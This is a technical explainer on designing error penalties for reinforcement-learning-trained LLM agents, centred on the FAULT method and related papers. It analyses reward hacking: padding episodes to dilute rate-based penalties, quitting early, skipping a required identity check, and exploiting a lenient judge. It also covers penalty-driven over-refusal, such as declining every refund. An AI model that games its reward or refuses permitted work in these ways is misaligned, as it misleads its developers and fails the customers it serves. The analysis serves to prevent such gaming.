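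Better weights may not fix a rubric that a model has learned to exploit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge given no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on rubric scores. This collapse in quality was not affected by changing the weights, but it was affected by changing how the reward combined the verdicts, in medicine and dialogue and to some extent in science.

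### Weights fitted from outcomes

Zhu and colleagues designed FAULT to fit its weights to outcomes, so that the kinds of error most strongly linked to failure receive the largest penalties.

For each attempt, FAULT first calculates a rate for each kind of error by dividing the number of verified errors of that kind by the number of steps. It then compares these rates between successful and failed attempts at the same task. Comparing across tasks would be misleading, because hard tasks tend to produce both more errors and more failures, even when the errors don't cause the failures.

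The comparison uses a logistic regression, which models the probability that an attempt succeeds as

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_q + \sum_k \beta_k x_k\Big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the rate of errors of kind $k$, and $\alpha_q$ measures how easy task $q$ is. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. FAULT uses the coefficient $\beta_k$. If it is negative, attempts with more errors of kind $k$ succeed less often.

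FAULT doesn't have to estimate how easy each task is. It takes the number of successes in a group as given, and calculates how likely it was that those particular attempts would be the successful ones. The term $\alpha_q$ then cancels. With one success, one failure and one kind of error, the probability is

$$\frac{e^{\beta x_s}}{e^{\beta x_s}+e^{\beta x_f}}$$

where $x_s$ is the error rate in the successful attempt and $x_f$ the rate in the failed one. If the failed attempt has the higher rate, a negative $\beta$ makes the observed result more likely. FAULT looks for the coefficients that best explain the results of all groups together, with a correction for small samples and a pull towards zero that guards against overreacting to limited data.

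Groups in which all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail can't contribute to fitting the weights, because each of those results can occur in only one way. Zhu and colleagues collected 2,880 ALFWorld attempts before reinforcement learning, and the first fit could use 792 of them, from 99 groups. The resulting weights still apply to same-outcome groups during training.

FAULT then turns the coefficients into severity weights. It sets the weight to zero for any kind of error with a positive coefficient, so it never rewards an error. For the rest, it drops the minus sign and divides by the largest value, so the most severe kind of error always has a weight of 1. In the first fit only, it also multiplies each coefficient by how much that error's rate varies between attempts.

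Only 8 of the 20 kinds of error started with a weight above zero. The highest, 1.00, was for miscellaneous outputs that the environment couldn't execute. The next three were 0.60 for misreading the state that the task required, 0.48 for misjudging why an action had failed, and 0.32 for a miscellaneous category of giving up too early. The other four were 0.12 or lower.

During reinforcement learning, FAULT refits the coefficients every ten updates from update 30, using attempts from the latest 50 updates. It blends 70% of the old value with 30% of the new one to avoid sudden jumps. If a new coefficient is positive, meaning the error now seems to accompany success, FAULT keeps the old value. New weights apply only from the next update, so a batch's outcomes never affect its own penalties.

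### How the fitted weights changed

Search-state amnesia, in which the agent forgets where it has searched, started with no weight because its coefficient in the first fit was +0.18. At the first refit its coefficient was the most negative of all, so it received a weight of 1 and remained the most heavily penalized error until the end of training. By then, error types that had started with no weight made up 68% of the total weight.

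The agent's behaviour changed during training, but so did the way FAULT fitted the coefficients. The first fit included attempt length as a possible explanation for failure, and the later fits did not. The initial data contained 1,107 pairs of a success and a failure at the same task. The successful attempt was shorter in 1,085 of them and the same length in the other 22. An agent that keeps returning to places it has searched fails largely because it runs out of steps, so the first fit may have attributed those failures to length rather than to the amnesia itself.

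The first weights also rested on a weak signal. For the most heavily weighted type of error, a rise of one standard deviation in its rate was associated with a fall of only about 0.2% in the odds of success. The pull towards zero explains some of this. Dividing by the largest value hides how weak the signal is, because the top error type gets a weight of 1 however weak the evidence. The number of error types given a weight also varied with the data, from 6 with 1,440 initial attempts to 8 with 2,880 and 3 with 4,320, although the larger sets also included attempts from later versions of the agent.

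Refitting is a reasonable response to weights this unstable, but how much it helps is unclear. Zhu and colleagues trained one agent with the initial weights throughout and calculated what refitting would have produced. The rank correlation between the two sets of weights fell from 0.63 at update 30 to −0.07 at update 160, so the two orderings were essentially unrelated by the end. Yet that agent solved 120 of 134 test tasks, against 122 for the full method, in single runs that also differed in another setting. The exact weights may matter less than penalizing specific steps at all.

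### What fitted weights leave out

A fitted weight measures how strongly an error correlates with failure, not whether it causes failure, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the refund agent sometimes opens the wrong account and then looks up the order repeatedly because the details don't match. The repeated lookups would correlate with failure and could get a high weight, even though the mistake was opening the wrong account. The regression can separate the two if the detector catches both, but if it catches only the lookups, the penalty discourages the step that might have revealed the mistake.

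A bigger problem is that an error can be harmful without making the task fail. Suppose the outcome reward depends only on whether the agent closes the ticket with a refund to the right person. The agent succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts when it checks the customer's identity, and in 90 of 100 when it skips the check, because fewer customers give up. Skipping the check is correlated with success, so its fitted coefficient is positive and its penalty weight is zero. Refitting on more data would only make the estimate more certain. The outcome reward encourages the agent to skip the check, and the fitted penalty doesn't discourage it.

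Fitted weights don't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones either, because the outcome reward is 0 both for paying the wrong customer and for giving up. If each always leads to failure, the outcomes would give FAULT no basis for penalizing the wrong payment more.

Rare errors are also difficult to weight. On ALFWorld, Zhu and colleagues gave a kind of error its own weight only if it had at least ten verified examples and its frequency ranked in the top 60% of the candidates. If the refund agent paid the wrong customer once in every thousand attempts, 2,880 attempts would contain about three examples, so FAULT would either leave the error without a weight or merge it into a broader family, where more common and less serious errors would dominate the estimate.

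Other fitted methods have a related limitation. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces a rubric's fixed points with a model from educational testing. A criterion counts for more if it separates good responses from poor ones, just as a test question is informative if strong and weak students tend to answer it differently. This makes better use of the judge's verdicts, but how informative a criterion is can differ from how important it is. The method also assumes that all criteria measure a single underlying quality. That assumption fails when the agent closes more tickets by skipping the identity check.

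A developer can combine the two approaches. Fitted weights suit errors that matter mainly because they waste steps or lead to failure, such as malformed calls and repeated lookups. For errors that do harm even when the task succeeds, a person should set a minimum weight that refitting can't lower. For the refund agent, the minimum could be 0.3 for skipping the identity check and 1.0 for paying the wrong customer. The developer then needs to scale down the fitted weights before combining them with the others. FAULT always sets its largest weight to 1, so without scaling, a repeated lookup could be penalized as heavily as paying the wrong customer.

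## Allowing for the length of the episode

The total penalty depends on the length of the episode as well as on the severity weights. An agent that takes more steps usually makes more errors, even if it is just as careful. A developer can base the penalty on the number of errors, on errors per step, or on errors per step multiplied by a fixed expected length. With all three, the agent can still lower its penalty without becoming more careful.

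### Count, rate and expected length

The formula in the first section bases the penalty on the number of errors. Suppose each error reduces the reward by 0.2 and the refund agent makes one error for every ten steps. A complicated refund that takes 30 steps incurs 0.6 in penalties. If the agent has a 50% chance of success and success gives a reward of 1, trying has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, lower than the 0 it would get by quitting at once. For a refund that takes 50 steps, the penalties come to 1.0, so even an agent certain to succeed would do no better than by quitting.

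GRPO compares attempts within a task, so a count-based penalty doesn't put long tasks at a disadvantage against short ones, but it does favour quitting over persistence within a task. Suppose seven of eight attempts go through all 30 steps and only one of them succeeds, while the eighth attempt quits at once. The rewards are 0.4 for the success, −0.6 for each of the six failures and 0 for quitting, with a mean of −0.4. Quitting gets an advantage of +0.4, half that of the success. Without the penalty, quitting would have the same negative advantage as the failures.

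Penalizing errors by rate removes the extra penalty on long tasks. Three errors in 30 steps and six errors in 60 both give a rate of 0.1. But the agent can lower its penalty by padding the episode. If it adds 30 harmless steps to the 30-step episode, such as rereading the refund policy, the rate halves to 0.05.

A rate is also small, so a developer would normally multiply it by a fixed length, such as the 30 steps a refund is expected to take. The table shows the penalty under each method at 0.2 per error.

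| Attempt | Steps | Errors | By count | By rate | Rate × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quits at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops after ten steps | 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Completes a 30-step refund | 30 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Same refund with 30 harmless steps added | 60 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Completes a 60-step refund | 60 | 6 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

With the scaled rate, an agent can't reduce its penalty by stopping after ten steps instead of finishing. Quitting before the first error still avoids any penalty, though, while trying the 30-step refund is still worth −0.1. Multiplying by 30 also makes padding 30 times as valuable, since the extra steps now reduce the penalty by 0.30 instead of 0.01.

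Under either kind of rate, the penalty for an error depends on the length of the episode. An error in a 10-step episode is penalized three times as heavily as one in a 30-step episode. This is reasonable for malformed calls and repeated lookups, where the developer cares about how much of the agent's work is wasted. It makes little sense for a refund to the wrong customer, which costs the shop the same amount however many steps came before it. A developer could penalize wasted steps by rate and serious errors by count.

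### How FAULT scales the rate

FAULT multiplies the rate by a fixed length. Zhu and colleagues chose a rate because longer attempts accumulate more diagnosed errors, so a count would reward the agent merely for making shorter attempts. They measure the mean number of steps in the first batch of attempts, before reinforcement learning has changed the agent, and set the penalty strength to a fixed multiple of that mean. For an attempt of exactly the mean length, this multiplication cancels the division by the number of steps, so the penalty is the same as a count would give.

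The measured length stays fixed even if the agent's attempts become shorter. Judging from the ALFWorld settings, the mean was initially about 26.5 steps, and by the end of training it was about 12. At the same strength, the penalty for an error in a 12-step attempt is about 2.2 times what it would be by count. The penalty per error therefore grows as attempts get shorter, unless the developer lowers the strength.

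Padding still lowers the penalty, and two details of FAULT increase the effect. First, FAULT adds an extra half of the earliest error's weight before dividing by the number of steps. If two attempts each have one error of weight 1 every ten steps, a 10-step attempt scores 0.15 before scaling and a 30-step attempt scores about 0.117, even though their error rates are equal. Second, once an attempt reaches the limit of five errors per diagnosis, another error of the same weight adds nothing to the count, but the extra step still lowers the rate.

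For question-answering episodes of at most four steps, Zhu and colleagues based the penalty on whether a family of errors appeared at all. Extra steps can't dilute this penalty, but repeating an error doesn't increase it.

On ALFWorld, the step limit does much to discourage padding. An attempt that hasn't finished after 30 steps fails, so an agent that pads risks losing the whole success reward. Every failed attempt ran to the limit, so the agent couldn't dilute the penalty on a failure by making it longer. For the same reason, these runs provide little evidence about early quitting. A refund agent, however, could quit early by ending the conversation at any point.

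Discounting the success reward also helps. FAULT makes two comparisons, one between steps taken in similar situations and one across all attempts at the task. Only the first discounts the reward, by 5% (compounded) for each step that remains before the end. If the agent adds ten steps before succeeding, the reward this comparison credits to every earlier step falls by 40%.

The detector can also treat padding as an error. Under FAULT, the share of steps that were valid commands but had no effect fell from 3.0% to 1.7% during training, while it rose from 2.6% to 3.8% in a GRPO run that started from the same fine-tuned model. So the FAULT agent didn't learn the crudest form of padding, but a step that looks useful, such as checking one more cupboard, might not count as an error.

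### Did FAULT's episodes get shorter?

Over the last ten updates, training attempts averaged about 12.0 steps with FAULT, 21.7 with GRPO, and 13.8 with SEED, which trains the agent on written lessons from its past attempts. The GRPO run in this comparison started from the original model, without the training on diagnoses that FAULT's agent received first.

Zhu and colleagues caution that the mean length also falls when more attempts succeed, because failures always last 30 steps. They don't report separate lengths for successes and failures, but the success rates on the test tasks, 91.0% for the FAULT agent and 49.3% for the GRPO agent, allow a rough estimate. If each agent succeeded as often in training, successful attempts would have averaged about 10 steps with FAULT and 13 with GRPO. The difference in failure rates would then account for about 8 of the 9.7 steps between the two means.

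The short episodes are also weak evidence that the agent wouldn't pad. FAULT reduces the penalty strength to zero by the end of training, so the agent had almost nothing to gain from padding during those last ten updates. A better test would compare the lengths of successful attempts while the penalty was at its strongest.

Shorter episodes didn't always go with more success either. The version of FAULT that kept its initial severity weights averaged 11.4 steps over the same ten updates, but solved two fewer test tasks than the full method.

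### Allowances based on the task

Padding works because the error count is divided by the number of steps, which the agent controls. A developer can instead base the allowance on how much work the task requires.

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, did this for agents that use tools such as banking and calendar systems. Their reward includes credit for covering the calls in a reference solution, which encourages unnecessary calls because each one is another chance to match something. They counter this with a budget. If the reference solution has $n$ calls and the agent makes $m$, the budget $B$ and the penalty are

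$$B = n + \lceil \beta n \rceil, \qquad \text{penalty} = \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\; m - B)}{B}$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, so an agent that makes nine calls is three over and has a penalty of 0.25. If an agent is three over on a task that needs eight calls, the penalty is 0.125, because the budget is 12. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward. The agent can't enlarge the budget by making more calls, and if it quits early it loses the credit for the calls it didn't make.

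The allowance for extra calls appeared to matter a lot. When Abdelaziz and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, so that any call beyond the reference number was over budget, a 4-billion-parameter model lost a total of about 9 points across three benchmarks. It lost only about 5.7 points when they removed the whole penalty. However, 6.6 of the roughly 9 points came from one benchmark, where the same model's score also fell by 6.4 points when a different model generated the training data. Abdelaziz and colleagues describe the results of that change as within noise.

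A developer could make a similar allowance for errors by dividing the error count by the number of steps in the reference solution, instead of the number the agent took. Six errors on a refund with a 60-step reference solution would then have the same penalty as three errors on one with a 30-step solution, and the agent couldn't lower either penalty by adding unnecessary steps. Within a single task, though, the divisor is fixed, so the agent could still lower its penalty by stopping partway and making fewer errors.

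Many tasks have no reference solution. In *LightSearcher*, Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead compared the agent with its own past attempts. Their agent answers questions by searching for information, and for each question they store the fewest searches that any past correct attempt needed. A later correct answer earns a bonus that shrinks with every search above that minimum. A perfect answer earns 1.00 with no excess searches, about 0.74 with one and 0.61 with two. A wrong answer earns no bonus, so searching less can't raise its reward. The weights ensure that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, however many searches it took.

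The full system combines this bonus with written lessons and a worked example, which it puts in the agent's prompt during training. In that system, the bonus reduced searches on one benchmark from 2.06 to 1.62 per question, and accuracy barely changed. Without the lessons and example, the bonus cut searches from 2.16 to 1.03, and the accuracy score fell from 51.3 to 49.3. The agent seems to have skipped some useful searches, perhaps because it can't know in advance which questions it will get right without searching.

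A minimum taken from past successes can also reward skipping a required check. If the refund agent once skipped the identity check and still paid the right customer, that attempt could set the minimum, and every later attempt that included the check would be one call over it. The developer should set the minimum only from attempts that included all the required checks.

Training can also penalise length directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model earned rewards for its reasoning steps as well as its answers. Without a length penalty, its responses grew uncontrollably without a matching gain in accuracy. But *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, warns that with a length penalty, accuracy often collapses early in training as responses get shorter. One method it describes, GRPO-λ, applies the penalty only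 to groups in which enough attempts are correct.

### Length in the training update

The length of an attempt can affect how strongly training responds to a given penalty. The original form of GRPO averages the update over the tokens (word fragments) in each attempt, and then over attempts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this weakens the penalty on long wrong answers.

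Suppose two failed refund attempts each have an advantage of −0.2, but the agent wrote 500 tokens in one and 2,000 in the other. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.0004 in the short attempt and −0.0001 in the long one, so training discourages each choice in the long attempt less. If the reward penalizes the error rate, padding an attempt would both shrink the penalty and weaken the update from the penalty that remains.

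Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions. Under GRPO, its responses kept getting longer after its reward had largely stopped improving. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides each response's loss by the same constant instead of by its length, and doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test benchmarks. Liu and colleagues made both changes together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

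Other work also links wrong answers to growing length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones under GRPO, though hard questions could cause both the length and the mistakes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is modest in GRPO, because the contributions from good and bad responses roughly balance, but larger in a variant called GSPO.

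Later training recipes differ in how they handle length. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as *HISPO* (2026) explains. Every token then has the same weight for a given advantage, so the 2,000-token failure contributes four times as much to the update as the 500-token one.

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EviRover*, rejected giving every token equal weight for an agent that searches images and the web, because a few long attempts can dominate the update. If seven attempts have 1,000 tokens each and an eighth has 9,000, the eighth gets 56% of the weight. By their formula, the group is then worth only about 2.9 equally weighted attempts. They went back to averaging within each attempt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also recommends this averaging, on the grounds that equal weight per token rewards length whether or not the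 answer is correct.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the coding agent in the Cursor editor, instead describes removing the division by length because dividing introduces a bias. Cursor also trains on attempts that exceed the length limit. If a developer dropped those attempts, an agent could escape its error penalties by running past the limit.

Much of this disagreement is about whether to weight steps or attempts equally. In the policy gradient from the first section, every step contributes its full advantage, however long the attempt is. Dividing by a constant keeps the steps equally weighted, and so does dividing by the total tokens in the group, at least within that group. Averaging within each attempt weights the attempts equally instead, so each step in a long attempt counts for less. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing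 that average makes the update noisier.

Weighting every token equally seems safer for error penalties, because the agent can't then weaken a penalty in the update by writing more. FAULT does this by averaging over all the agent's tokens in a batch. Padding can still lower the error rate in the agent's reward, but the update doesn't dilute the penalty a second time.

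## How large the penalty should be, and how it should change during training

The size of the penalty relative to the reward for success determines how much risk is worth taking. One way to choose the penalty is to decide how sure the agent should be before it acts.

### Choosing a size from the confidence the agent needs

As the first section showed, if a right action earns 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and not acting earns 0, acting pays only when the probability $p$ of being right is high enough:

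$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% when $c$ is 1, 83% when it is 5, and 96% when it is 25. A developer who wants a threshold of $t$ can set $c = t/(1-t)$. For example, if each correct automatic refund saves the shop £4 of staff time and each refund to the wrong customer costs it £80, then $c$ is 20, and the agent should pay only when it is more than 95% sure.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to made-up answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. They proposed stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ for each wrong answer.

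Some avoidance is therefore what the developer asked for. At $c = 5$, an agent that is 70% sure and can't check further should decline. A fall in refunds therefore doesn't prove gaming, and developers need other measurements to separate wanted from unwanted avoidance.

The threshold also depends on the detector. Suppose it catches a share $d$ of wrong payments and wrongly flags a share $f$ of right ones. A right payment then earns $1 - fc$ on average and a wrong one loses $dc$, so paying is worthwhile only if

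$$p > \frac{dc}{1+(d-f)c}$$

| Penalty $c$ | Threshold with a perfect detector | Threshold if the detector catches 90% and wrongly flags 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 90% |
| 9 | 90% | 99% |
| 25 | 96% | Never worth paying |

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a correct payment earns no reward on average once the penalty $c$ reaches 10, so the agent does best by refusing every refund, however sure it is that the refund is due. False alarms therefore limit how large a penalty a developer can use. For a penalty of 25, the false-alarm rate has to be well below 4%.

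Large penalties also affect what the agent learns from the other attempts in a group. Suppose that in eight attempts at one refund, the agent pays correctly in five, declines in two and pays the wrong customer in one. With $c = 20$, the mean reward is −1.875. Declining gets an advantage of +1.875, even though the five correct payments show that the refund was possible. If the wrong payment had been correct, declining would have had an advantage of −0.75.

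Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the distortion worse. A correct payment then scores 2.3 higher than declining in the group without a wrong payment, but only 0.15 higher in the group with one, because the single large penalty increases the standard deviation. The agent still learns to avoid wrong payments, but it learns very little about the difference between paying correctly and not paying.

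### What happened when researchers varied the size

Few papers report results for several penalty sizes. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does so for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on household tasks in ALFWorld and on shopping tasks. The penalty applies whenever a step returns an observation that the agent has already seen in that episode. ALFWorld returns the same message for every impossible action, so the agent is penalized for each impossible action in an episode after the first.

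They tried three penalty sizes. The table also shows the total penalty each would give in a typical early episode. After about 25 updates without a penalty, the agent's ALFWorld episodes averaged 47 steps, and about 70% of those steps, or roughly 33, repeated an observation.

| Penalty per repeat, as a share of the success reward | Total for 33 repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.3 | Training became unstable |
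| 1/40 | 0.8 | Clear, consistent improvement |
| 1/100 | 0.3 | Same as no penalty |

Dupty and colleagues don't explain why the largest penalty failed, but it may have outweighed the reward for success. At 1/10 per repeat, an episode that succeeded after 33 repeats would score −2.3, far below a failed episode with few repeats. At 1/40, it would still score above zero. They give no figures for the two rejected sizes. They tested the size they kept by comparing one run with the penalty and one without. After 100 updates, the agent trained with the penalty succeeded in 58% of episodes in familiar scenes, against 39% for the agent trained without it.

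The fraction 1/40 is unlikely to carry over to other agents, because its effect depends on how many errors an episode contains. In the runs of Zhu and colleagues, FAULT penalized each error far more heavily. In an attempt of average initial length, the penalty for one error of the most heavily weighted kind is a tenth of the success reward early in training and three tenths at the peak, and the first error is penalized 50% more. Most kinds of error have smaller penalties, and FAULT limits the total to nine tenths of the success reward. In both systems, the settings that worked kept the typical total penalty below the reward for success. Two systems are too few to establish a rule, but this is a reasonable starting point.

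Small penalties may be enough for errors that an agent can easily avoid. In the ALFWorld runs of Zhu and colleagues, each invalid action received a penalty of 0.1, which is 1/100 of the reward of 10 for success. Invalid actions became rarer under all three methods for which the researchers tracked them. But the penalty may not be the cause, because the success reward also discourages invalid actions, which use up steps.

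### When a small penalty wasn't enough

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *MACO-RL* how a penalty for malformed calls failed and a much harsher rule followed. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on several kinds of work at once, including office tasks with email, calendars and documents. A judging model that helped score the office tasks was too lenient about broken tool calls. At update 93, one episode received the full reward of 1.0 even though the system had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. Two updates later, every office episode used for training contained rejected calls, which affected 94% of turns.

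Three times, the researchers had to go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and change the rules.

| Restarted from | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| – | None | Reward collapsed by update 97 |
| Update 70 | Subtract 0.1 per format error, but never go below 0 | Performance degraded again at update 146 |
| Update 130 | Halve the limit on response length and cut the turn limit from 150 to 50 | Reward collapsed at update 187 |
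| Update 170 | End the episode with a reward of 0 at the first malformed call | Training stayed stable to update 270 |

The 0.1 penalty worked poorly when an episode had very few format errors or very many. An otherwise perfect episode with one malformed call still earned 0.9, so in a group where most attempts scored less, training reinforced everything the agent wrote in that episode, including the malformed call. And because the reward couldn't fall below zero, an episode with ten format errors scored the same as one with ninety. If every attempt in a group contained at least ten, all would score zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

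Ending the episode with a reward of zero removes the first weakness. Zero is the lowest possible reward, so an episode with a malformed call can never have a positive advantage. The rule also gives the agent no reason to quit early, because an attempt that ends in zero is no worse than giving up, whereas a subtracted penalty can push the reward below zero.

However, the rule is only practical for errors that the agent already avoids nearly all the time. If the agent makes a malformed call in 2% of turns, only 36% of 50-turn episodes reach the end, compared with 78% if it makes one in 0.5% of turns. The rule also ignores severity, so it would treat one malformed call by the refund agent the same as a refund to the wrong customer.

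We also can't tell how much the last change contributed, because Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier changes, along with stricter grading that gave credit only for calls that had worked. The final run was stable for 100 updates, while the two previous repairs failed after 76 and 57. That is encouraging, but a slower collapse might have come later.

### A cap that keeps successes above failures

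A developer may want strong penalties without ever teaching the agent that a clean failure is better than a flawed success. FAULT does this with a cap. The penalty for attempt $i$ is

$$P_i = \min(\lambda S_i,\; 0.9\,\Delta R)$$

where $S_i$ is the attempt's error score, based on the rate of errors and their weights, and $\Delta R$ is the gap between the rewards for success and failure. On ALFWorld the gap is 10, so no penalty can exceed 9.

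The proof that a success still outranks a failure takes two lines. Let $s$ be a successful attempt and $f$ a failed one at the same task:

$$(\Delta R - P_s) - (0 - P_f) = \Delta R - P_s + P_f$$

$$\ge \Delta R - P_s \;\ge\; 0.1\,\Delta R \;>\; 0$$

On ALFWorld, a success therefore always scores at least 1 point more than a failure. Subtracting the group's mean changes both scores equally, so the gap remains. FAULT divides each penalty among the steps where the errors occurred. No step's share can exceed the total, so the gap is also at least 1 point at each step.

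The guarantee covers FAULT's comparison across all attempts at a task, but not its second comparison between steps taken in similar situations or the separate penalty for invalid actions. It also depends on success being all or nothing. For shopping tasks, where rewards range from 0 to 10 according to how well the purchase matches the request, it applies only to pairs of attempts more than 9 points apart. A purchase worth 8 could still end up below one worth 5.

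In practice the cap rarely mattered. It reduced the penalty in 56 of 20,480 attempts, all of them successes. Without the cap, one error of the most heavily weighted kind would subtract about 12 points from a 10-step success at the peak penalty strength, more than success is worth. In a 30-step failure it would subtract about 4.

When an agent's failures can do harm, the cap may keep the penalty too small to make the agent act only when it is confident enough. If a refund to the wrong customer can lose at most 0.9 of the success reward, the confidence threshold can't exceed 0.9/1.9, or 47%. A shop that wants a threshold of 80% needs a penalty four times the success reward. But the proof uses the cap only on the successful attempt, and a larger penalty on the failed one widens the gap between the two. A developer could therefore cap penalties on successes and leave those on failures uncapped.

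Capped penalties on successes can still discourage errors. Under the cap, the refund agent always scores higher for skipping the identity check and succeeding than for checking and failing, but training depends on how the two behaviours score on average. In the earlier example, skipping the check raised the success rate from 80% to 90%, so any reliably detected penalty above 0.1 makes checking the better choice. The cap allows penalties of up to 0.9.

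### Starting low and fading out

The right strength can change as the agent improves. Early in training, an agent makes many errors and seldom succeeds, so a strong penalty may teach it to quit before it has learned how to do the task. If it succeeds with probability $p$ and its errors have an average total severity of $s$ per attempt, trying earns $p - \lambda s$ on average. Trying beats quitting only while

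$$\lambda < \frac{p}{s}$$

Suppose the refund agent starts with a 10% success rate and an average severity of 0.4. Any penalty strength above 0.25 then makes quitting the better choice. Once the agent succeeds 70% of the time with an average severity of 0.2, that limit rises to 3.5. Starting with a low penalty strength also limits the damage from severity weights fitted to early, unrepresentative attempts.

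*Kimi k1.5* (2025) made a similar choice about penalizing long answers. It found that a length penalty could slow early training, so it trained without one at first and then applied it at constant strength.

An error penalty generally changes which behaviour scores best, and a faulty detector penalizes some good steps. If the penalty fades to zero by the end of training, the last updates depend on the outcome reward alone, so the agent has some chance to unlearn habits that only served to avoid penalties. Fading makes sense when the penalty is meant to help the agent learn, as it is for malformed calls, but less so when the developer objects to the error itself.

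FAULT does both. During warm-up the strength stays at a constant low value, and afterwards it follows half a cosine wave from its peak down to zero:

$$\lambda_u = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{warm}} & \text{if } u \le U_w \\[4pt] \dfrac{\lambda_{\text{peak}}}{2}\left[1+\cos\left(\pi\,\dfrac{u-U_w}{U-U_w}\right)\right] & \text{if } u > U_w \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is the current update number, $U_w$ is the last warm-up update, and $U$ is the total number of updates, which was 160. For the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, $\lambda_{\text{warm}}$ was 26.5 and $\lambda_{\text{peak}}$ was 79.5. These values look large next to the success reward of 10 because FAULT multiplies them by a per-step error rate, and the expected episode length is built into them.

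Under the formula, the strength jumps from 26.5 to almost 79.5 on the first update after warm-up. It falls to 40 halfway through the decay and to 12 three quarters of the way through. Zhu and colleagues tripled the strength after warm-up in five of their six configurations. In the sixth, a smaller model on the shopping tasks, the peak equaled the warm-up value.

The extra training signal fades as the penalty strength decreases. The 95% figure reported earlier, for groups with usable differences, is based on error scores before FAULT multiplies them by the strength. Based on the penalties FAULT applied, the figure for the whole run is 84.6%. The two measures stay within two percentage points of each other for the first 120 updates, but in the last 20 updates only 20% of groups have a usable difference in penalty.

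### Is the schedule what made FAULT work?

When Zhu and colleagues kept the penalty's strength constant, the agent solved 79.1% of the ALFWorld test tasks, compared with 91.0% with the schedule. The difference appears large, at about 16 of 134 tasks. Taken at face value, the results would also mean that a constant penalty did not help, because GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares steps taken in similar situations, reached 80.6% from the same starting model without any diagnostic penalty.

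But the runs were not matched, as Zhu and colleagues point out. The full method came from a later batch than the constant-strength version. The only other variant in the later batch kept its initial severity weights, had no cap, and scored 89.6%. The run with a frozen diagnoser, which also used constant strength, came from the earlier batch. The runs with a schedule were therefore also the later ones, so anything else that changed between the batches could explain the gap. Chance could explain some of it too, because each variant was trained only once. A fair test would repeat both versions several times with the same code, and would include a constant strength equal to the schedule's average, so that the two agents receive a similar total penalty.

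### Starting strong instead

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a strong penalty and weakens it. Its agents answer difficult questions by searching a large collection of documents. From time to time, the agent summarizes its progress and cites the earlier turns it considers important. If at least two failed attempts at the same question cite a similar turn and no successful attempt does, training multiplies that turn's negative advantage by a weight of 1 or more.

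Yin and colleagues start the weight on their extra penalty high, to discourage searches that repeatedly lead nowhere and to stabilize the agent's searching, and lower it later to leave more room for exploration. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 34.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 40.6% to 26.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Without it, the smaller model searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer. These results support having the penalty, but because the test removed it entirely, they don't show whether it is better to start strong than weak.

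The two schedules conflict less than they appear to. FAULT subtracts a penalty from the reward of every attempt, including successes, so a strong early penalty could make trying worse than giving up. Self-Credit increases blame only within failed attempts. Giving up counts as failing, so it is no better for the agent than a wrong answer, and the main reason for starting with a low penalty doesn't apply to Self-Credit. Both methods also reduce the penalty towards the end of training, but FAULT removes its diagnostic penalty entirely, while Self-Credit keeps the ordinary blame for failure.

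### Do the errors come back when the penalty fades?

There is little evidence on how an agent would behave after many updates without the penalty, because FAULT's penalty strength reaches zero only at the final update and Zhu and colleagues did not train the agent any further.

The last part of the run weakly suggests that the agent did not go back to wasting steps as the penalty faded. Its episodes got shorter, averaging 12.6 steps over the last 40 updates, 12.0 over the last 10 and 11.4 over the last 5. But a few updates give the agent little time to start wasting steps again, and a higher success rate also shortens the average.

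Whether an error returns when the penalty is reduced should depend on how the error affects the outcome reward. An agent that searches the same cupboard repeatedly runs out of steps and fails, so the outcome reward still discourages this after the penalty is gone. Skipping the identity check, by contrast, raises the refund agent's success rate by 10 percentage points, so training starts to favour skipping again once the penalty falls below that benefit.

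Skipping could return slowly at first and be easy to miss. If the penalty has reduced skipping to 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight contain an attempt that skips the check. Training can reinforce skipping only in those groups. As skipping becomes more common, more groups contain it and the habit grows faster. A developer who looks at the error rate on the day the penalty reaches zero would see nothing wrong. It would be better to continue training for at least as long as the fade lasted and measure the error rate throughout.

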